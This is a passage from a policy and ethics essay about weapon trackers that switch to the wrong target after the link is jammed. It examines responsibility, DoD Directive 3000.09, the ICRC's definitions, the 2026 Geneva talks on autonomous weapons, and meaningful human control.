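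The US Department of Defense comes closest to defending the comparison with a stray shell. Its Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The 2012 first edition counted malfunctions, software errors and degraded communications among the causes, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. When a shell falls short, neither the gunner nor the shell has chosen the house it hits. On this view, a swap is the same kind of event, because a person aimed at one thing and the equipment hit another.

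A tracker that switches from the designated target to another object has not malfunctioned, since it is following the highest score as its designers intended. Nothing malfunctions when the wind carries a shell off course either, so the lack of a malfunction does not distinguish a swap from an ordinary miss.

A better objection is that a shell's chance of hitting an object near the target depends on how far away the object is, not on whether it is a truck, a bus or a haystack. Suppose shells scatter around the aim point with a standard deviation of 20 metres in each direction, and a direct hit means landing within 5 metres of a vehicle's centre. Each shell then has about a 3 percent chance of hitting the vehicle the gunner aimed at, and a 0.4 percent chance of hitting another one 40 metres away. At 100 metres, the other vehicle is practically safe from a direct hit. A tracker, however, may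 pass over a haystack beside the target and switch to a bus 100 metres away. An officer planning artillery fire can draw a circle around the aim point and check who is inside it, but no such circle contains everyone a swap could endanger.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, similarly said in November 2026 that autonomous weapons may be unpredictable, unlike a bullet, which has a distinct path. The Associated Press reported this in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV.

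The shell comparison fits track drift better. If the lock slides from the truck to the road behind it, the weapon explodes close to its intended target, on ground that the software did not select as a match for the truck.

### A selection by the machine

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, argued in *Semi-Autonomous and on Their Own* (2015) that a missile that has to find its target after launch is the one selecting it, whatever its operator intended. His argument extends to a tracker that switches from a truck to a bus. When a Brimstone missile searches a kill box, its software compares several vehicles and the missile strikes the best match. The tracker also compares candidates, and its comparison determines what the weapon strikes.

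But a score also decides the outcome when the lock holds. In every frame the tracker scores the possible positions and reports the best one, which usually lies on the operator's truck. If a swap is a selection because a score decided the outcome, then every correct frame is a selection too, and every homing missile selects its own target throughout its flight. If only the wrong frames count as selections, then "selection" just means error.

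The line could instead depend on whether the box is still connected to the operator's mark. During unbroken tracking, each box starts from the previous one, in a chain that leads back to the mark. If the truck disappears into smoke for five seconds, the chain breaks, and the software has to choose among the vehicles that come out, using a stored picture that may fit several of them. That seems to count as a selection, even when the software picks the correct truck. A swap between two consecutive frames is harder to classify, because the chain was intact and the software followed it onto the wrong object.

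Saying that the machine selected the object doesn't identify who is responsible for the strike. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a sufficiently autonomous weapon could leave nobody to fairly blame, because its programmer and commander didn't control what it did and punishing a machine makes no sense. This problem is weaker for a tracker, because a person did start the attack on a particular object. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) rejects the idea that such systems decide anything. It says a human always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful.

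### A risk somebody accepted

The ICRC's position also supports the third reading. The ICRC asks commanders who use autonomous weapons to assess, when they activate the weapon, every strike it could make over the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for any change they can reasonably foresee. Its analysis covers weapons that select their own targets and excludes those that only lock onto a target someone else has defined, but the reasoning carries over to a weapon that can switch targets. For such a weapon, the moment comparable to activation is the loss of the link, because the operator can look again until then.

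This is very demanding if applied strictly. A camera with a 60-degree view covers a strip about 1,150 metres wide at a distance of 1,000 metres. If the link fails there, the operator would have to vouch for every similar vehicle in that strip. At 200 metres the strip is about 230 metres wide. Trackers that search only a small window around the last position have fewer candidates, and the problem almost disappears when the target is alone in a field. In an armoured column, every candidate may be a lawful target. But an operator who expects jamming could hardly vouch for every similar vehicle on a road that refugees share with the army.

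The harm that a commander should expect at release also depends on how often the lock goes wrong. Let $q$ be the probability of a swap, $C_{\text{marked}}$ the expected civilian deaths if the weapon hits the marked object, and $C_{\text{other}}$ the expected deaths if it hits the other one:

$$E = (1-q)\,C_{\text{marked}} + q\,C_{\text{other}}$$

If the truck stands alone and a strike on the bus would kill ten people, the expected number of deaths is ten times $q$, the probability that the lock swaps to the bus. That is 0.01 deaths if $q$ is one in 1,000 and 1 death if it is one in ten. The law doesn't reduce to this formula, but a commander who doesn't know whether $q$ is a thousandth or a tenth can't claim to have weighed the risk.

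A risk can therefore be foreseeable in general even if nobody knowingly accepted it. Engineers know that trackers sometimes switch to the wrong object, while the operator may have learned only that a box on the screen means a lock. In that case, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who knew about the risk and didn't tell the operator, or who could have measured it and didn't.

### What the American directive requires

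The current public edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous system, such as a homing munition that locks on after launch, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes both definitions.

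The first definition depends on what the weapon can do, and the second on what its makers or users intend. Under the second, a drone that switches to the wrong truck is still semi-autonomous, because it was intended to engage only the marked truck, and its strike counts as a failure. The classification would change if the designers had given the drone a fallback mode that attacks any vehicle of the right type, because that strike would be intended. An operator can also select a whole column as a "specific target group", and a switch to another vehicle in the column would then stay within that selection.

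Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode don't need these approvals, but both kinds must pass realistic testing against opponents who take countermeasures.

The directive also requires weapons of both kinds to complete an engagement within time, area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Without a link to its operator, it can't obtain input, so it has to abort by one of the methods already built into some munitions.

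A lock that moves to another object without breaking wouldn't trigger this rule, because the software still registers a lock. The wrong truck may be ten metres from the right one, and a strike on it could still fall within the permitted area and time. The sentence doesn't mention the target's identity, though that is arguably one of the "other" constraints. The directive doesn't cover laser-guided munitions, because the Pentagon counts them as manually guided, even though a laser spot can land on something the operator never aimed at.

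The wording of the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons may change. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, an Argentine website's copy of a Bloomberg report. That deadline fell in early September. In July, Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* and described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

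The Pentagon had already revised its general doctrine on targeting in April 2026. The new version anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's copy of the Bloomberg report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Under the directive's definitions, that statement could also be true of a drone that had just switched from its designated target to a bus.

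### Where the ICRC and the Geneva talks draw the line

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensor data match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC states that autonomy in "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not in itself make a weapon autonomous.

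An ordinary lock falls outside the ICRC's definition because the stored image came from one particular truck. After a swap, though, the user's situation closely matches the ICRC's description of autonomous weapons, since the user didn't choose the object struck and probably doesn't know what it was. If the software loses the truck and then accepts any vehicle that looks enough like it, the stored image is working like a target profile.

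Governments have discussed a third definition in Geneva, in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates shortly before the group adopted its final report in September 2026 that the equivalent paragraph covers systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers built them for. The transcript was generated by software and is not an official record. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose.

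The chair also distinguished two kinds of target group. One is a group that the people carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. The other is a class of objects within which the system determines what to strike. A weapon that works this second way falls within the definition. An operator who marks a column of six trucks has identified a group, while one who marks "the vehicles on this road" is probably describing a class.

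None of the three definitions mentions swaps, so the table shows the most plausible reading of each.

| What the weapon does after the link fails | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC definition | Chair's explanation in Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps to a lookalike during tracking | Semi-autonomous, with an unintended engagement | Outside | Unclear whether an error shows a capability |
| Loses the target, searches for it and accepts a lookalike | Semi-autonomous, if the designers meant it to find only the marked object | Arguable | Arguable, leaning inside |
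| Loses the target and attacks any object of the same class | Autonomous | Inside | Inside |

The Geneva test gives the least weight to designers' good intentions. But if every error counted as a capability, the test would cover almost every homing missile, and governments that own thousands of them would be unlikely to accept that. On a narrower reading, a weapon has the capability if its software includes a function for choosing among candidates without the operator. Re-acquisition usually involves such a function, while a momentary swap results from a function meant to follow one object.

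The ordinary laws of war still apply to a weapon that falls outside all three definitions. The ICRC notes that the law prohibits any weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A weapon whose tracker constantly switched targets in normal conditions of use could already fall under that ban. One whose tracker switches only in crowded scenes might be lawful to own but unlawful to use there.

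### Whether the weapon responds to human reasons

Philosophers have tried to define human control without relying on who pressed which button. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. The first is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. They call this "tracking", a different meaning from the tracking done by a seeker's software.

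Suppose the operator marked a truck because armed men had climbed into it. If the men get out and children climb in, the reason for the attack is gone. While the link works, the operator can see this and abort, so the person and the weapon together still respond to whether the reason holds. Once the link fails, they can't, so by this standard control is lost even if the weapon stays on the marked truck and hits it.

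A strike on the wrong object can still serve the operator's reason for choosing the target. If the operator wanted to stop an armoured column and any vehicle in it would do, a weapon that switches from the third tank to the fourth still serves that purpose. But a switch to the next vehicle defeats the purpose if the operator wanted to hit the one truck carrying the radar. The box on the screen looks the same in both cases, so an investigator would need to know why the operator marked that vehicle.

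Their second condition, "tracing", requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. A swap can fail this condition when no one person has all the relevant knowledge. An engineer may know how often the tracker confuses similar vehicles but not that a bus was behind the truck, while the operator may have seen the bus but not known the error rate. Training operators on the error rate could close that gap, if someone has measured it.

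Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't provide a threshold for how responsive to human reasons a system must be, which limits the use of their theory in a weapons review. A bullet stops responding to reasons as soon as it leaves the barrel, but few people would call a rifle uncontrolled. The most plausible difference between a rifle and a drone that flies for a minute without a link is time. The shooter's reasons are unlikely to change in the second or two that a bullet is in flight, but the drone's instructions have much longer to become out of date.

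In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts identified three things an operator needs to control a weapon: an understanding of how the system works and where it is weak, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to scrutinise the machine's output instead of trusting it. An operator who loses the video link loses the second and third. In a later study of loitering munitions, they doubted how much control operators have in practice when they authorise a strike, and argued that each weapon fielded this way helps make a reduced human role seem normal.

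Their argument applies to terminal guidance, with one reservation. An operator who marks a truck ten seconds before impact has made a much more specific choice than one who sends a munition to search an area. Losing the link doesn't change the quality of that choice, but it removes the guarantee that the choice determines what the weapon strikes.

### Whether unguided fire would be worse

The strongest argument for tolerating swaps is that the alternatives may kill more bystanders. Law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that it would be wrong to give up real reductions in battlefield harm just to ensure that a human can always be held accountable. They were writing about autonomous weapons in general, but their argument clearly applies to a lock that survives jamming.

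As a rough comparison, each shell in the earlier example has a 3 percent chance of hitting the intended vehicle, so a hit takes about 32 shells on average. Each shell also has a 0.4 percent chance of hitting the vehicle 40 metres away, so the neighbour takes about 0.14 direct hits for every hit on the target. This leaves out fragments and the 30 or so shells that land elsewhere. In the earlier example of two drone brigades, brigade A hit one wrong object for every 80 right ones, or about 0.01 per correct hit, and brigade B hit 15 for every 80, or 0.19. By this narrow measure, brigade A did much better than the shells and brigade B did worse.

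A jammed drone that has no lock also falls somewhere its operator did not choose. If lock-on guidance cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, as CSIS reports, about seven fewer armed drones go astray for each target. In a town, that reduction could save more people than are killed when drones lock onto the wrong object.

Total harm to bystanders also depends on how often armies attack. If guidance cuts the rate of harm per attack to a quarter, but an army makes five times as many attacks because they now succeed, total harm rises by a quarter. Guidance also makes it practical to attack a moving truck on a busy street, where a commander might never have allowed artillery fire. A fair comparison therefore has to account for the attacks that would have happened without guidance, and nobody has published such a comparison.

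Supporters of strict control also argue from responsibility. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told delegates in Geneva that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Artillery weakens that claim. A battery commander can answer for a shell that hits a house nobody looked at, because the commander chose the aim point, knew the spread of the shells and decided that the risk was acceptable. The error of today's trackers is unknown, so the coalition's argument still has force, but better testing could answer much of it without restoring the video link.

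### Who would answer, and from what record

Several people could be responsible for parts of the same wrong-object strike, and each part needs different evidence.

| Person | What they might answer for | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Marking a target among lookalikes, or not aborting while the link worked | The picture at the moment of marking, and a log of the link |
| Commander | Allowing locks where jamming and similar civilian vehicles were likely | Orders, and the error rates the commander had received |
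| Officials who tested and bought the weapon | Fielding a tracker without measuring how often it swaps | Test plans and results |
| Manufacturer | Hiding known errors, or adding a fallback that accepts poor matches | The software version and its documentation |

Without such records, the operator is the easiest person to blame, since the operator's mark is the only visible human act. It can also happen that nobody is held criminally responsible. US Central Command reasoned that the Kunduz strike was not a war crime because nobody intended it, and the same reasoning would cover almost any case in which a weapon switches targets. Disciplinary measures, payments to victims and state responsibility would remain, but they all depend on someone establishing what happened.

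American policy calls for some transparency but doesn't clearly require a record of each lock. The 2023 directive says that relevant personnel should be able to audit the technology and data sources, and one of its principles for AI is that systems be "traceable". That principle concerns how people develop and document the technology, so a weapon could satisfy it and still destroy the only record of its tracking box on impact. The 2023 edition also made an unhelpful change in wording. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required the operator's interface to provide "traceable feedback on system status", but the 2023 edition requires "transparent" feedback. An operator can read a transparent display during the attack, but "traceable" suggests feedback that an investigator could follow afterwards.

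### The Geneva text of September 2026

The same issue came up in Geneva, where the draft that the expert group considered in the summer required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable in operation, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC listed this requirement among the paragraphs that governments had to keep. It also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers, returns to civilian use and is then struck. This limit would make a target's status less likely to change during the weapon's flight, but it wouldn't stop a lock from moving from a tank to a tractor.

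On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of that day's meeting, he acknowledged that one paragraph, apparently the same one, used terms that some delegations did not regard as agreed in the laws of war. He said he had kept it and added clarifications because many others considered it very important.

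The paragraph lost its key terms on the last night of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version doesn't mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also lost its references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The adopted report still defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human judgement and control, and restricts systems that can't comply. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the text is not binding, and Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement.

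The group officially adopted the report by consensus on Friday 4 September, as its chair later told a United Nations meeting. Human Rights Watch and Reuters date the agreement to the following day, probably because the chair had stopped the clock on Friday evening so that delegates could continue.

Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the references to human judgement and control don't require constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use, and that the text permits autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. On that understanding, a drone that continues toward a marked truck after losing its link would comply. A drone that switched to the bus would have gone outside those parameters, but no provision that Human Rights Watch describes would require it to keep a record of this.

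### The November conference

The convention's members met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty and that Ukraine was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one. The convention decides by consensus among its 128 parties, so any one of them can block a proposal. LB.ua reports that Russia obstructed stronger limits and that the United States didn't support binding rules either.

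Early on 21 November the conference settled for a two-year mandate. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group is to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one, and pointed to the 163 states that had backed such negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

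The new mandate also leaves open whether a weapon that loses its target and locks onto another is autonomous. The chair had called the September definition a working one, and Türkiye noted that the paragraph doesn't bind future understandings. Governments that want to exempt homing munitions can therefore still ask for a test based on intention, like the one in the American directive. Those that want to include re-acquisition can ask the experts to write the chair's explanation into the text.
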